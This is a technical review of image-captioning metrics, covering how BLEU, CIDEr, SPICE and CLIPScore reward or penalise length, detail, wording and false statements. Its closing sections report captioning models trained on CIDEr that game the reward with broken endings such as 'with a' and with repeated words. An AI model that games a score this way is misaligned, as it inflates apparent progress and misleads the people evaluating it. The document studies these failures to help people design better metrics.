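The formula supports them, but the penalty is small. Suppose a candidate has five facts, four of which match, and the merged reference graph has 25. The score is 8/30, or 0.27. If the candidate adds a colour that no reference mentions, the score drops to 8/31, or 0.26. If any reference mentions it, the score rises to 10/31, or 0.32. In general, adding a fact raises the expected score if its chance of a match exceeds half the current score. The captioner that scored 0.746 on BLEU-1 has a SPICE score of 0.197, so an added fact needs only about a 10% chance of a match to raise its expected score. A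 detail that one person in ten mentions has a 41% chance of appearing in at least one of five references. SPICE should therefore favour adding most details that anyone is at all likely to mention.

Anderson and colleagues found some support for this in the 2015 COCO captioning challenge, where people had rated each system's captions for detail on a scale from 1 to 5. Across 15 systems and a set of human captions, the correlation between average detail and the metric's score was 0.46 for SPICE, −0.10 for METEOR, −0.21 for CIDEr, −0.55 for ROUGE-L and −0.63 for BLEU-4. From this, Anderson and colleagues conclude that only SPICE rewards detail. But with 16 data points, the SPICE correlation falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07), and the correlations for METEOR and CIDEr are indistinguishable from zero. The negative correlations for BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L are significant, so the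 evidence that those two metrics favour less detailed captions is stronger than the evidence that SPICE favours more detailed ones.

### Captioners trained to be specific

If the metrics favour generic captions, a system that learns to write more specific ones should score lower. Lindh and colleagues tested this with a second model that retrieves images from captions. This model compared each generated caption with the correct image and a similar one, and the researchers adjusted the captioner so that its captions fitted the correct image better. They kept the retrieval model fixed, which prevented the two models from developing a code that works only between them.

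In the best version, the share of distinct captions rose from 76% to 84%, the vocabulary grew from 812 words to 1,052, and the correct image's average rank improved from 39 to 32. Over the same training, CIDEr fell from 1.036 to 0.980, BLEU-4 from 0.320 to 0.307 and SPICE from 0.197 to 0.188. Captions averaged 9.6 words before and 9.4 after, so length does not explain these drops. Lower relevance may explain some of them. In one published example, the new model describes an unusual wooden structure but leaves out the skateboard, which is more important in the picture. Nobody rated the captions, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop reflects worse captions.

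Luo, Price and colleagues (2018) did test captions on people in *Discriminability objective for training descriptive captions*. They trained a captioner with a reward equal to the CIDEr score minus λ times a penalty for captions that a retrieval model could not match to the right image. Workers then saw a caption with two similar images and chose the one it described. The last column of the table shows the share of captions for which at least four of five workers chose correctly.

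| Captions | CIDEr | BLEU-4 | SPICE | Correct image chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr reward only | 1.260 | 0.387 | 0.226 | 56% |
| Mild penalty (λ = 1) | 1.277 | 0.397 | 0.230 | 62% |
| Strong penalty (λ = 10) | 1.143 | 0.354 | 0.220 | 65% |
| Human | – | – | – | 82% |

With the mild penalty, the captions became more specific and every metric improved. Only the strong penalty produced the expected conflict between specificity and metric scores, and some of the loss in scores comes from worse language, as in the caption "a sunset of a sunset with a sunset". SPICE fell the least because some of its sub-scores rose. On the validation images, the strong penalty raised the sub-score for colours from 7.2 to 12.9 and the one for object counts from 8.9 to 15.7, while the one for relations fell from 6.2 to 5.4.

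The human captions are by far the most specific, even though their writers never saw the competing images. The references therefore contain plenty of distinguishing detail, but this detail differs from one reference to the next, so averaging removes most of it.

To use this variation among the references, Wang and colleagues devised CIDErBtw ("between-set CIDEr"), the average CIDEr score of a caption against the references of five similar images. A low value means the caption would not suit those other images. The generic caption "A living room with a couch and a table" scores 141.5 for the first photograph, while the four human captions score between 40 and 73. An unrelated caption would also score low, so CIDErBtw is meaningful only alongside a measure of accuracy.

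Ordinary training weights an image's five references equally. Wang and colleagues gave more weight to references with a low CIDErBtw, so that the model learned more from "bathed in sunlight" than from "living room". With these weights, their best model, a transformer already trained on CIDEr scores, rose from 125.1 to 128.1 on CIDEr and fell from 86.7 to 84.7 on CIDErBtw, where lower is better. Retrieval also improved slightly. When people compared captions from two models with and without the new weights, they found the reweighted captions more distinctive about 70% of the time and more accurate about 60% of the time.

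The rise in CIDEr seems odd because the system had already trained on CIDEr. Wang and colleagues point to the metric's rare-word weights, which give a large reward for matching a distinctive word. They suspect that ordinary training gets stuck on common words, because these match every reference a little, and never finds the better solution. This explanation is speculative, but it fits Luo and colleagues' finding that a push towards specificity also raised CIDEr at first.

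Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022) found a limit to these gains when they varied the strength of the weighting in *On Distinctive Image Captioning via Comparing and Reweighting*. CIDEr rose from 125.4 without weighting to 128.0 at a low setting, then fell to 125.0 at the highest. The share of captions that retrieved the right image peaked at a higher setting than CIDEr. Captioners of that period were evidently more generic than was best for their CIDEr scores, and more specificity lowered the scores only past a certain point.

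### How far CIDEr falls as captions become more specific

Kornblith, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding image captioning models toward more specific captions*, went well past that point. They changed how a trained model chooses its words. At each step the model predicts the next word twice, once with the image and once without, and a technique called classifier-free guidance exaggerates the difference. Words that would suit any picture lose ground to words that this picture makes more likely. In effect, the model looks for a caption with a high value of

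p(caption) × p(image | caption)^γ

where γ is the strength of the guidance. At γ = 1 the model behaves as usual, and higher values favour captions from which one could guess the image. The researchers measured specificity by having CLIP search the COCO test images for the best fit to each caption. Recall@1 is the share of captions for which the correct image came first.

| γ | CIDEr | BLEU-4 | METEOR | Recall@1 | Words per caption |
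|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 126.1 | 36.1 | 30.5 | 26.5% | 9.6 |
| 1.2 | 124.1 | 35.1 | 30.0 | 31.3% | 9.6 |
| 1.5 | 113.2 | 31.5 | 28.4 | 36.6% | 9.4 |
| 2.0 | 78.6 | 20.9 | 23.3 | 44.6% | 9.3 |
| 3.0 | 41.7 | 11.5 | 17.1 | 49.4% | 10.7 |

At γ = 1.2, recall rises by almost five points and CIDEr falls by two. At γ = 2, CIDEr is down by 38%, BLEU-4 by 42% and METEOR by 24%. Average length barely changes up to γ = 2, so the CIDEr-D length penalty can account for little of the fall in CIDEr. The guided captions were also easier to match to their images with two retrieval models other than CLIP.

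Many of the changes replace a general word with a specific one, such as "car" with "station wagon" or "birds" with "crested cranes". Replacing a word lowers the score more than adding one, because the caption also loses the general word's match. In the calculation for CIDEr with k = 8, adding a word of weight 3 that no reference contains lowers the score by 31%, and putting it in place of one of the eight matched n-grams lowers it by 38%. Human writers usually call a German Shepherd just a dog, as Kornblith and colleagues observe, so the breed name will seldom match a reference.

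Naming the breed also gives the system more chances to be wrong. On 8,580 photographs of dogs, guidance at γ = 2 raised the share of captions with a breed name from 1.9% to 42.4%, while the share of those names that were correct fell from 61.7% to 58.5%. About a quarter of the guided captions therefore named the right breed, and nearly a fifth named a wrong one. CIDEr gives right and wrong breed names similar scores when the references contain "dog" but no breed.

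People showed no significant preference between the two kinds of caption when asked only which was better or only which was more descriptive. When asked both questions together, they rated the unguided captions slightly better (50.5% to 46.6%) and the guided ones slightly more descriptive (52.7% to 45.8%). The 38% fall in CIDEr is disproportionately large compared with these differences.

Still, part of the fall reflects damaged language, since the captions at γ = 3 contain repetitions such as "woody woody" and invented words such as "misshappi". Kornblith and colleagues also tried guidance from a language model prompted with descriptive captions, and reached 39.6% recall with a CIDEr of 114.4. Classifier-free guidance on the same captioning model gave 39.0% and 109.3. How much CIDEr falls as captions become more specific thus depends somewhat on the method, though no setting raised recall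 that far without lowering CIDEr.

### Familiar wording and false statements

An n-gram metric does not separate false words from true words that are missing from the references. If the brown dog is on a beach, the candidate "a brown dog runs along the road" is false, but it keeps most of the reference's wording and gets a BLEU-4 of 0.81, higher than the 0.59 for the true caption with the wet dog.

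Chen and colleagues ran a test of this kind on CoTalk, a dataset of aerial and satellite images. They had a language model rewrite each human caption in two ways. One version was a paraphrase that kept the meaning but changed the vocabulary and sentence structure. The other kept nearly all the wording but introduced an error, such as the wrong object or spatial relation. A metric that measured accuracy would score the paraphrase higher.

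| Metric | Faithful paraphrase | Familiar wording with an error |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 41.4 | 91.4 |
| BLEU-4 | 8.7 | 86.1 |
| METEOR | 21.2 | 54.3 |
| ROUGE | 34.7 | 91.6 |
| CIDEr | 11.4 | 437.6 |
| SPICE | 21.1 | 82.7 |
| CLIPScore | 74.0 | 74.9 |

Every reference-based metric scored the false version far higher than the paraphrase. The false captions scored ten times as high on BLEU-4 and 38 times as high on CIDEr, since both metrics depend on sequences of words and a paraphrase breaks nearly all of them. BLEU-1 had the smallest ratio, about 2.2, probably because it counts single words and ignores their order. METEOR and ROUGE came next, at about 2.6. SPICE accepts synonyms and ignores word order, yet it gave the false captions four times the score of the paraphrases. Changing "cars are parked at" to "a lot full of vehicles" alters the relation as well as the nouns, and SPICE gives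 no partial credit, so most of the match is lost.

The test is deliberately extreme because the false captions are near-copies of human captions, which no captioning system has access to at test time. The gaps are therefore a poor guide to the size of the error in an ordinary comparison. A language model also wrote both versions, and some paraphrases may have changed the meaning slightly, but that is unlikely to explain differences this large. A system that is unsure what a picture shows can score higher with a stock phrase that contains a wrong noun than with an accurate description in less common words.

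CLIPScore gave the two versions almost the same score, with the false one 0.9 points ahead. Similarity to the reference wording cannot be the reason, because CLIPScore uses no references. Chen and colleagues attribute the result to CLIP condensing a whole caption into a single vector, which changes little when one word is wrong.

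## How CLIPScore responds to length, detail and wording

CLIPScore's biases come from CLIP, the model it uses to measure how well a text fits a picture, and from how OpenAI trained that model. CLIPScore uses no references, so the length of the references and the number of people who mention a detail can't explain these biases.

### What CLIP learned to match

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which outputs a single vector. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two together on batches of 32,768 images with their captions. For each batch, the model has to work out which of the 32,768 × 32,768 possible pairings are real. Training raises the cosine similarity of the real pairs and lowers that of all the others. For one image, the model turns the similarities into probabilities:

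P(right caption) = e^(s · cos(right caption, image)) / sum over all captions in the batch of e^(s · cos(caption, image))

The scale s is also learned, up to a cap of 100. The loss is the average of the negative logarithm of this probability and the negative logarithm of the probability of picking the right image given a caption.

Suppose s is at its cap and all the wrong captions are equally similar to the image. The right caption then gets a probability of one half if its cosine is 0.10 higher than theirs, and 99% if it is 0.15 higher. Widening the gap further barely reduces the training loss. Most of the other 32,767 captions in the batch describe unrelated pictures, so naming the main subject should usually be enough to create a gap of that size. A fine detail helps only if the batch contains a similar picture, and correct word order should matter even less.

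Measurements of CLIP fit this reasoning. In *Helping CLIP See Both the Forest and the Trees* (2025), replacing an object's correct label with a wrong one lowered the similarity score by 5.91 on average. Keeping the label but replacing a fitting detail with one from another category, as in "a bird with blue wheel", lowered it by only 0.23.

### From similarity to a score

CLIPScore is a rescaled cosine:

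CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(caption, image), 0)

Hessel and colleagues observed cosines between roughly 0 and 0.4, so they multiplied them by 2.5 to stretch them over the range from 0 to 1. They also put "A photo depicts" before each candidate caption, which slightly improved agreement with human ratings. A system's score is the average over all its captions.

In practice, scores fill only part of the range. Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues (2022), in *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility*, found that descriptions had an average CLIPScore of 0.73 when paired with their own images and 0.43 when paired with random ones. Because these averages differ by only 0.30, a difference of a few hundredths between two captions is not negligible.

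RefCLIPScore adds the references. It is the harmonic mean of the CLIPScore and the candidate's cosine similarity to the closest reference, with CLIP's text encoder supplying the vectors for both texts:

RefCLIPScore = 2AB / (A + B), where A = CLIPScore and B = max(cos(caption, closest reference), 0)

With A = 0.70 and B = 0.80, RefCLIPScore is 0.75. If the caption gains a true detail that no reference mentions, A might rise to 0.74 while B falls to 0.70, which lowers the score to 0.72. RefCLIPScore can therefore penalise unusual details much as other reference-based metrics do, though it uses only the closest reference.

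### The 77-token limit

CLIP's text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens, including a marker at each end. *A Picture is Worth More Than 77 Text Tokens (2023)* introduced a dataset of images with dense descriptions that average 1,111 words, or 1,279 CLIP tokens (about 1.15 per word). The markers and CLIPScore's prefix, "A photo depicts", leave room for roughly 60 words of a caption, so only about 6% of an average description in that dataset fits.

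Text beyond CLIP's input limit is usually cut off, so two captions with the same first 60 words get the same score even if one continues with accurate details and the other with invented ones. This can make a score look stable across lengths, as it probably did for the longest captions in the remote-sensing test. The wordiest vision-language model that Sarto and colleagues measured averaged 124 words per caption, so about half of a typical caption from that model would not affect its CLIPScore.

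*A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) found that close to 100% of its long machine-written captions exceeded CLIP's token limit. Newer encoders have the same problem. SigLIP2 takes only 64 tokens, and *Clipstral* (2026) lists it with PE-Core and C-RADIOv4 among the models that still truncate long texts.

Even within the input limit, CLIP makes less use of later text. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-CLIP*, gave CLIP progressively longer portions of detailed captions and measured how often it found the right picture among 200 similar urban scenes. Accuracy grew only slowly after the first 20 tokens, or about 17 words. The researchers' own model, trained on long captions, kept improving as the input grew, which shows that the later text contained useful information. They attribute CLIP's weakness to its training texts, which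 were mostly short. CLIP learns a separate vector for each position in the text, and the vectors for later positions got little training.

Raising the limit does not fully solve this. Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *CLIP Is Shortsighted*, found that models adapted to long captions still depend heavily on an opening sentence that summarises the picture. Swapping the first and fourth sentences lowered retrieval on DOCCI, a set of detailed captions, by 9.7%, and removing the opening sentence lowered it by 17.1%. A metric built on such a model could favour captions that start with a summary over equally informative ones that do not.

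Some researchers split long captions instead. *Graph-Based Captioning* (2024) scores each sentence separately and averages the results, and *UPME* (2025) does the same with 77-token segments taken at regular intervals. *UPME* presents averaging as a way to penalize verbosity, since a segment of irrelevant text lowers the mean. But a true sentence also lowers the mean if it fits the picture less closely than the rest, such as one about a small object in the background. Averaging can therefore penalize late details that truncation would ignore. Published CLIPScores for detailed captions are hard to compare unless the papers state which method they used.

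### Does a longer caption score higher?

Among very short texts, CLIP often gives longer sentences higher scores. Castro, Ignat and Mihalcea (2023), in *Scalable Performance Analysis for Vision-Language Models*, analysed CLIP's scores on a dataset of over 48,000 image-sentence pairs. Each sentence came with a matching picture and a similar one that differed in the subject, verb or object. CLIP did worst on sentences of about three words. The scores of three-word sentences with the right picture overlapped heavily with those of six-word sentences with the wrong one, so a longer false sentence can score higher than a short true one. However, the longer sentences also gave more information, and all the sentences were short by captioning standards.

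A comparison by Hessel and colleagues is evidence against a general preference for longer captions in CLIPScore. They captioned 250 personal photographs that had never been online with two systems, then chose the more accurate caption for each by majority. They chose the shorter caption 72% of the time, and CLIPScore gave the chosen caption the higher score in 86% of cases. Even if the shorter caption had been chosen in all of the remaining 14%, CLIPScore would still have scored the shorter caption higher in 58% of the pairs. The test was small and used only two captioning systems, but a metric that rewarded length itself would be very unlikely to produce this result.

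Kreiss and colleagues studied descriptions with a much wider range of lengths. They showed people images in Wikipedia articles and asked them to describe the images for someone who could not see them. The 272 descriptions ranged from 13 to 541 characters and averaged 24.9 words. CLIPScore did not correlate with their length. Truncation can explain little of this lack of correlation, because an average description would use less than half of the available tokens.

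Sixteen blind or low-vision participants then rated 68 of the descriptions, each of which received four ratings. Their overall ratings rose with length, which explained about 15% of the variance, whereas sighted participants' ratings did not. CLIPScore barely correlated with the blind and low-vision participants' overall ratings (0.075), so it did not give higher scores to the longer descriptions they found more useful. This is nearly the opposite of the usual complaint that metrics reward verbosity.

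The researchers also tested SPURTS, a metric that uses only the text. SPURTS scores rose with length. They also correlated with the blind and low-vision participants' ratings, but mostly because both depended on length. Adding SPURTS to length as a predictor raised the explained variance only from 15.2% to 16.6%. A metric can therefore correlate with human ratings because its length bias happens to match the raters' preference.

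Part of CLIPScore's poor agreement in this study comes from ignoring the article in which an image appears, not from length. A description of a park that focuses on its gazebo suits an article about gazebos but is little help in one about sculpture, yet CLIPScore gives it the same score in both. When Kreiss and colleagues added the article's text to the formula, the correlation with the blind and low-vision participants' overall ratings rose from 0.075 to 0.201.

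### Naming more of what is visible

Length and content usually increase together, so a correlation with length cannot show which of them affects the score. In *An Examination of the Robustness of Reference-Free Image Captioning Evaluation Metrics*, Ahmadi and Agrawal (2023) changed the content directly by writing captions for 19,412 COCO images from a template that named one, two or three objects in the picture, such as "There is a person and a sports ball." They also scored each caption with its words shuffled.

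| Objects named | CLIPScore, normal order | CLIPScore, shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.449 | 0.445 |
| Two | 0.512 | 0.499 |
| Three | 0.561 | 0.540 |

(The researchers rescaled the scores separately for each experiment, so the numbers are comparable only within one experiment.)

The second object added 0.063 and the third 0.049. In a separate test on 24,610 images, captions that named a large object scored higher on average (0.434) than captions that named a small one (0.396). Ahmadi and Agrawal note that they did not control for how noticeable the objects were, so this may account for some of the difference.

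Adding detail to a caption affects CLIPScore less reliably. *SPECS* (2025) split captions of 7,805 images into units that each add at least one visual detail, then added these one at a time and checked whether CLIP's similarity rose. A correct detail raised it in 62.6% of cases, compared with 50% by chance, and a detail taken from another image's caption lowered it in 68.3%. All the captions were meant to fit within CLIP's 77-token limit, so truncation is not the main cause. CLIPScore therefore favours correct added detail on average, but a rise in a single caption's score is weak evidence that the new detail is correct.

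CLIP also seems to favour detail only up to a point. In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Recognition with Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) used the version of CLIP on which CLIPScore is based to compare several true texts for the same COCO images. Texts with a single label, such as "a photo of a dog", scored lower than those that listed several labels, and both scored lower than ordinary COCO captions. But much longer and more informative descriptions from the Localized Narratives dataset also scored lower than COCO captions. Xu and colleagues conclude that scores are highest when a text is about as specific as the captions in CLIP's training data.

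This result is consistent with the object counts, because expanding a template from one object to three makes it more like an ordinary caption, whereas a long narrative is less like one. The narratives are also transcripts of speech, and this difference in style may have lowered their scores.

Under CIDEr or BLEU, the safest caption uses the words that many people use. CLIPScore gives no credit for popularity, and a very generic caption tends to score low even when it is true. Xu and colleagues found that single-label texts were much harder than real captions to separate from captions of random other images. Average precision, which would be 100 if every true text outscored every false one, was 55.7 for the labels and 94.8 for the COCO captions.

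### Padded and enriched captions

The captions that named more objects also had more words, so the object counts can't show which of the two affected CLIPScore. Kapur and colleagues created longer versions of COCO captions that can separate these effects, because some are padded with words that add no content and others are enriched with new content. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini describe each image directly.

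One measure of a caption's specificity is how high CLIPScore ranks the correct image among other images the caption might describe, called the contrast set. A rank closer to 1 means a more specific caption, but the rank depends on which images are in the set.

| Description | Mean rank among 5,000 images | Mean rank with a contrast set of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, from the image | 7.9 | 1.14 |
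| Enriched (content of five captions) | 12.2 | 1.22 |
| Original human caption | 26.8 | 1.52 |
| Padded | 34.2 | 1.67 |

The order was the same at all ten contrast-set sizes the researchers tried, from three images upwards. It also held after controlling for length, with enriched captions ranking their images about 21 places better than padded ones. But whether a caption was enriched or padded explained less than 2% of the variation in rank beyond what length explained. The averages are therefore informative about whole sets of captions but much less so about any single caption, as Kapur and colleagues stress.

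The padded captions did significantly worse than the originals, although padding adds no information and should leave the rank unchanged. The researchers suggest that CLIP's training data probably included COCO images with their captions, which would give the original captions a slight advantage over rewritten ones that were not in the data. This cannot explain why the enriched captions beat the originals, because they were also rewritten and would have had the same disadvantage.

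Style does not seem to explain why the study's thirty participants preferred enriched captions to padded ones of equal length. Neither word frequency nor a standard readability score predicted their choices, and both kinds of caption came from the same language model.

An invented detail can also set a caption apart, so false details might improve a caption's rank. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini make one detail false in each of 37 error-free enriched captions. The mean rank worsened from 17.1 to 30.9. On average, the poorer fit to the image outweighed any benefit from the false detail being unusual, though the sample was small and individual errors can still go undetected.

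The measure also does not account for relevance. A red-roofed house in the background may identify a picture better than the person in front of it, even if the reader does not care about the house. The rank also depends on the contrast set. If green walls are rarer in COCO than bathrooms with two toilets, mentioning the wall will improve the rank more than mentioning the toilets, even if the reverse is true outside COCO.

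The ranking compares different images for one caption, while CLIPScore is used to compare different captions for one image. If padding raised a caption's similarity to every image by the same amount, its CLIPScore would go up and its rank would not change. The ranks therefore show only that padding does not help CLIP identify the picture. The best evidence on the raw score comes from the study by Kreiss and colleagues, which found no correlation between CLIPScore and length, and from the remote-sensing test, where stretching the same facts from 18 to 55 words moved CLIPScore by less than half a point out of 100.

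These results support the claim that CLIPScore tends to reward captions that name more of what is visible, at least up to the length of an ordinary caption. There is no good evidence that it rewards empty padding. A longer caption may well score higher, but usually because of what the extra words describe.

### Scrambled and implausible wording

CLIPScore is much worse at judging grammar and sense. In the table of object counts, a shuffled caption with three objects scores 0.540, more than an intact caption with two (0.512). Shuffling the words lowers the score by at most 0.021, less than half of what a third object adds. So the scrambled sentence about the three girls and their games console should score only slightly lower than the original, even though a reader would find it hard to decipher.

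Ahmadi and Agrawal confirmed this on a larger scale. They turned questions and correct answers from a VQA dataset into 214,354 caption-like sentences and shuffled the words of each. The average score fell only from 0.469 to 0.450, and CLIPScore failed to rank the correct sentence above its shuffled version in 34.3% of cases. Word order does have some effect, since random choice would fail half the time.

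Another experiment tested whether a caption has to make sense. The researchers selected questions about colours, times, numbers and brands, and filled in four different answers. One picture shows a giraffe on brown grass.

| Answer used in the caption | Example | Average CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The color of the grass is brown. | 0.501 |
| Plausible but wrong | The color of the grass is green, white. | 0.474 |
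| An object in the picture | The color of the grass is giraffe. | 0.526 |
| Random | The color of the grass is grill. | 0.458 |

Over 23,841 such sets, the nonsensical captions that named a visible object scored higher than the true ones. The gap was especially wide for the giraffe picture, at 0.736 against 0.405. Only the nonsensical caption mentions the giraffe, and CLIP's training gives that word far more weight than the grammar around it.

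CLIPScore also often missed plausible errors. When Ahmadi and Agrawal compared correct captions with ones based on a VQA model's wrong answers, CLIPScore did not score the correct caption higher in 46.3% of cases, little better than chance. People failed to prefer the correct caption in 15.4% of a smaller sample. Negation also had little effect on the score. Reversing the answer to a yes-or-no question lowered the average from 0.457 to 0.450, and CLIPScore ranked the false version higher 41.4% of the time.

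These sentences came from templates or a language model, and few captioning systems would make errors like "grass is giraffe". CLIPScore's weakness on grammar may make little difference when ranking systems that already produce fluent text. It matters more when developers train a system to raise its CLIPScore, so *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022) added a separate reward for grammar.

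Reference-free metrics can largely avoid this weakness. UMIC, one such metric, is based on a different model and was trained on deliberately corrupted captions as well as correct ones. It failed in only 9.2% of cases in the same shuffling test. Its scores also barely changed with the number of objects named (0.205, 0.212 and 0.195 for one, two and three), so it was more sensitive to grammar than CLIPScore without sharing CLIPScore's preference for captions that name more objects.

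## What happens when systems are trained to raise the score

Developers also use metrics as training goals, which can make a bias matter more. Overrating an odd kind of caption does little harm if no system writes such captions. But a system trained on the metric tries many variations and keeps whatever scores higher, so it tends to find the overrated captions.

### Self-critical sequence training

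Captioning models first learn to predict each word of a human caption from the image and the preceding words. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to the word the person wrote. This raises CIDEr only indirectly, because CIDEr scores complete captions. The model also continues only human text during training, whereas in use it has to continue its own text, including any errors.

Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, added a second stage of training that addresses both problems. For each training image, it has four steps:

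1. The model writes a caption by drawing each word at random according to its probabilities. This is the sampled caption.
2. The model writes another caption by taking the most probable word each time, as it would in use. This is the greedy caption.
3. The metric scores both captions against the references.
4. Training subtracts the greedy score from the sampled score. If the difference is positive, the words of the sampled caption become more probable, and if it is negative, less probable.

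At each position in the caption, the change in the model's raw score for a word *w* is proportional to

(r(sampled) − r(greedy)) × (s(w) − p(w))

where r is the metric's score, p(w) is the word's current probability, and s(w) is 1 for the word that the model drew and 0 for all others. Subtracting the greedy score does not change the average direction of training, but it makes single updates much less noisy. The difference applies to the whole caption, so a useless word in a high-scoring caption becomes more probable along with the useful ones.

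Rennie and colleagues trained the same model on four metrics in turn:

| Training goal | CIDEr | METEOR | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human captions only | 90.9 | 24.1 | 28.6 | 52.3 |
| CIDEr | 106.3 | 25.5 | 31.9 | 54.3 |
| METEOR | 80.5 | 25.9 | 25.3 | 51.3 |
| BLEU | 94.4 | 24.6 | 33.2 | 53.9 |
| ROUGE-L | 97.7 | 24.5 | 31.6 | 55.4 |

Each metric was highest for the model trained on it. Training on CIDEr raised all four metrics, which is why CIDEr became the usual choice. Training on METEOR lowered the other three, CIDEr by more than ten points. Longer captions would produce this pattern, since METEOR gives precision little weight, but Rennie and colleagues do not report caption lengths.

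### Captions that end in "with a"

For the CIDEr reward, Rennie and colleagues used CIDEr-D, the version meant to prevent gaming. Even so, most of the gains at first came from fragments such as "with a" and "and a", because the reward ignored the end marker that a captioning model produces to finish a caption.

A small calculation shows why the marker matters. Suppose the only reference is "a dog runs on the beach" and the model is unsure of the last word. With equal weights for all n-grams, the CIDEr-D scores out of 10 are as follows (published scores are usually multiplied by 100):

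| Caption | End marker ignored | End marker scored as a word |
|---|---|---|
| a dog runs on the beach | 10 | 10 |
| a dog runs on the | 8.6 | 7.2 |
| a dog runs on the road | 7.6 | 6.6 |

If the reward doesn't count the end-of-sentence marker, stopping before the final noun earns a higher expected reward unless the model has at least a 41% chance of guessing the noun. For example, when the greedy caption ends in "road" and the sampled caption stops after "the", the sampled caption scores higher, so training reinforces the fragment. Counting the marker lowers the threshold to 17%, because the fragment's ending no longer matches the reference's.

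Rennie and colleagues report that including the marker completely solved the problem. *Consensus-based Sequence Training for Video Captioning* (2017) describes the same fault in captions such as "a woman is talking to a", and the same remedy removed most of the broken endings.

*A Thorough Review on Recent Deep Learning Methodologies for Image Captioning* (Elhagry and Kadaoui, 2021) gives a different explanation for the caption "a little girl holding a cat in a of a". CIDEr-D penalises captions that are too short but gives little weight to very common phrases, so a model can pad a caption with them without lowering its score much. The two explanations are compatible. The review also describes a system that adds SPICE to the reward, since a broken ending creates a relation that matches nothing in the references. But a model can game SPICE too, by repeating the same facts.

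Broken endings remained common after 2016. *Improving Reinforcement Learning Based Image Captioning with Natural Language Prior* (Guo et al., 2018) reports that two models trained on CIDEr ended 46.4% and 43.7% of their captions in phrases such as "with a", "on a" or "of a". One of these captions, "a tall building with a clock tower with a", had a CIDEr score of 160.1. Models trained only on human captions produced no such endings. The paper does not state whether the end marker was included when calculating the reward.

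Their remedy restricted which words the model could sample during training. They collected all four-word sequences that occur at least five times in the COCO training captions and allowed a word only if it completed one of these sequences. This reduced the choice at each step from more than 9,000 words to 56 on average. In a later version, a small language model trained on COCO captions ruled out improbable words instead. The table shows the results for the stronger of the two captioning models.

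| Training | CIDEr | BLEU-4 | METEOR | Broken endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human captions only | 95.1 | 29.2 | 24.8 | 0% |
| CIDEr reward | 105.7 | 32.3 | 25.2 | 43.7% |
| CIDEr reward, endings cut off afterwards | 100.8 | 30.8 | 24.1 | 0% |
| CIDEr reward, four-word sequences | 102.0 | 30.2 | 25.6 | 0% |
| CIDEr reward, language model | 105.9 | 32.8 | 25.4 | 0% |

Training on CIDEr raised the score by 10.6 points, but cutting the meaningless endings off the captions removed 4.9 of those points, nearly half of the apparent progress. Cutting the endings also lowered BLEU-4 and METEOR, so checking the CIDEr gain against those metrics would not have revealed the fault.

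Ten volunteers compared captions from the model restricted to four-word sequences with captions from the unrestricted one, for 200 images. They preferred the restricted model 400 times and the unrestricted one 251 times, with 349 ties. On the official COCO server, the unrestricted model had the higher CIDEr, 109.3 against 104.7, although 72.7% of its captions there had broken endings. In the researchers' own test, the language-model version matched the unrestricted model's CIDEr without any broken endings, so they are an easy way to get a high score but not a necessary one.

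### Repeating words to reach the reference length

CIDEr-D's length penalty allows for differences of a few words, which suits COCO captions but not those in the Portuguese dataset #PraCegoVer. This dataset consists of Instagram posts in which users described their pictures for blind readers, with one reference description per image. The references average 37.8 words, with a standard deviation of 26.8. If a reference has 38 words, the penalty leaves an accurate 18-word caption with only 0.4% of the CIDEr-D score it would otherwise receive.

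*CIDEr-R* gives an example of a caption from a model trained on CIDEr-D. The caption, for an aerial photograph of a bridge toll plaza, translates roughly as an "aerial aerial aerial" photo of a city, showing "houses houses, showing houses houses", with more houses in the background. Because of clipping, the surplus words earn no credit, but they bring the caption closer to the reference length, and the resulting gain in score can outweigh the loss in similarity.

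The metric CIDEr-R replaces the fixed length penalty with two others. With c for the length of the candidate and r for the length of the reference, they are

length penalty = e^(−(c − r)² / r²)

repetition penalty = product of f^(1/c) over all distinct words in the candidate

For a word that also occurs in the reference, f is 1 / (1 + the difference between its counts in the candidate and the reference). For any other word, f is 1 divided by its count in the candidate, so a word used once is not penalized. The metric multiplies the similarity by the repetition penalty raised to the power 0.8 and the length penalty raised to the power 0.2.

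The tolerance for length now grows with the reference. The 18-word caption with the 38-word reference has a length penalty of 0.76, or 0.95 after the exponent, so its brevity barely lowers its score. The repetition penalty is also fairly mild. A ten-word caption that uses one word four times, where the reference uses it once, loses about 10% of its score if its other words incur no penalty.

*CIDEr-R* compares the two training goals on several datasets. One of these datasets is a subset of COCO with a single, unusually long or short reference per image. These references average 13.7 words.

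| Dataset | Training goal | CIDEr-D | CIDEr-R | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | CIDEr-D | 120.5 | 121.6 | 21.1 |
| COCO | CIDEr-R | 116.2 | 124.2 | 20.3 |
| COCO, one reference | CIDEr-D | 97.9 | 101.0 | 22.7 |
| COCO, one reference | CIDEr-R | 93.5 | 110.5 | 23.5 |
| #PraCegoVer, up to 20 words | CIDEr-D | 9.5 | 10.2 | – |
| #PraCegoVer, up to 20 words | CIDEr-R | 10.9 | 16.1 | – |
| #PraCegoVer, all lengths | CIDEr-D | 4.7 | 10.8 | – |
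| #PraCegoVer, all lengths | CIDEr-R | 3.3 | 12.6 | – |

On ordinary COCO data, training on CIDEr-R instead of CIDEr-D lowers the CIDEr-D score by 4.3 points and SPICE by 0.8, so there is little reason to switch. On the part of COCO with a single reference per image and more variable reference lengths, training on CIDEr-R gives the higher SPICE score. Repetition also appears there, where a model trained on CIDEr-D described "a yellow and yellow boat", so the problem can occur without long references.

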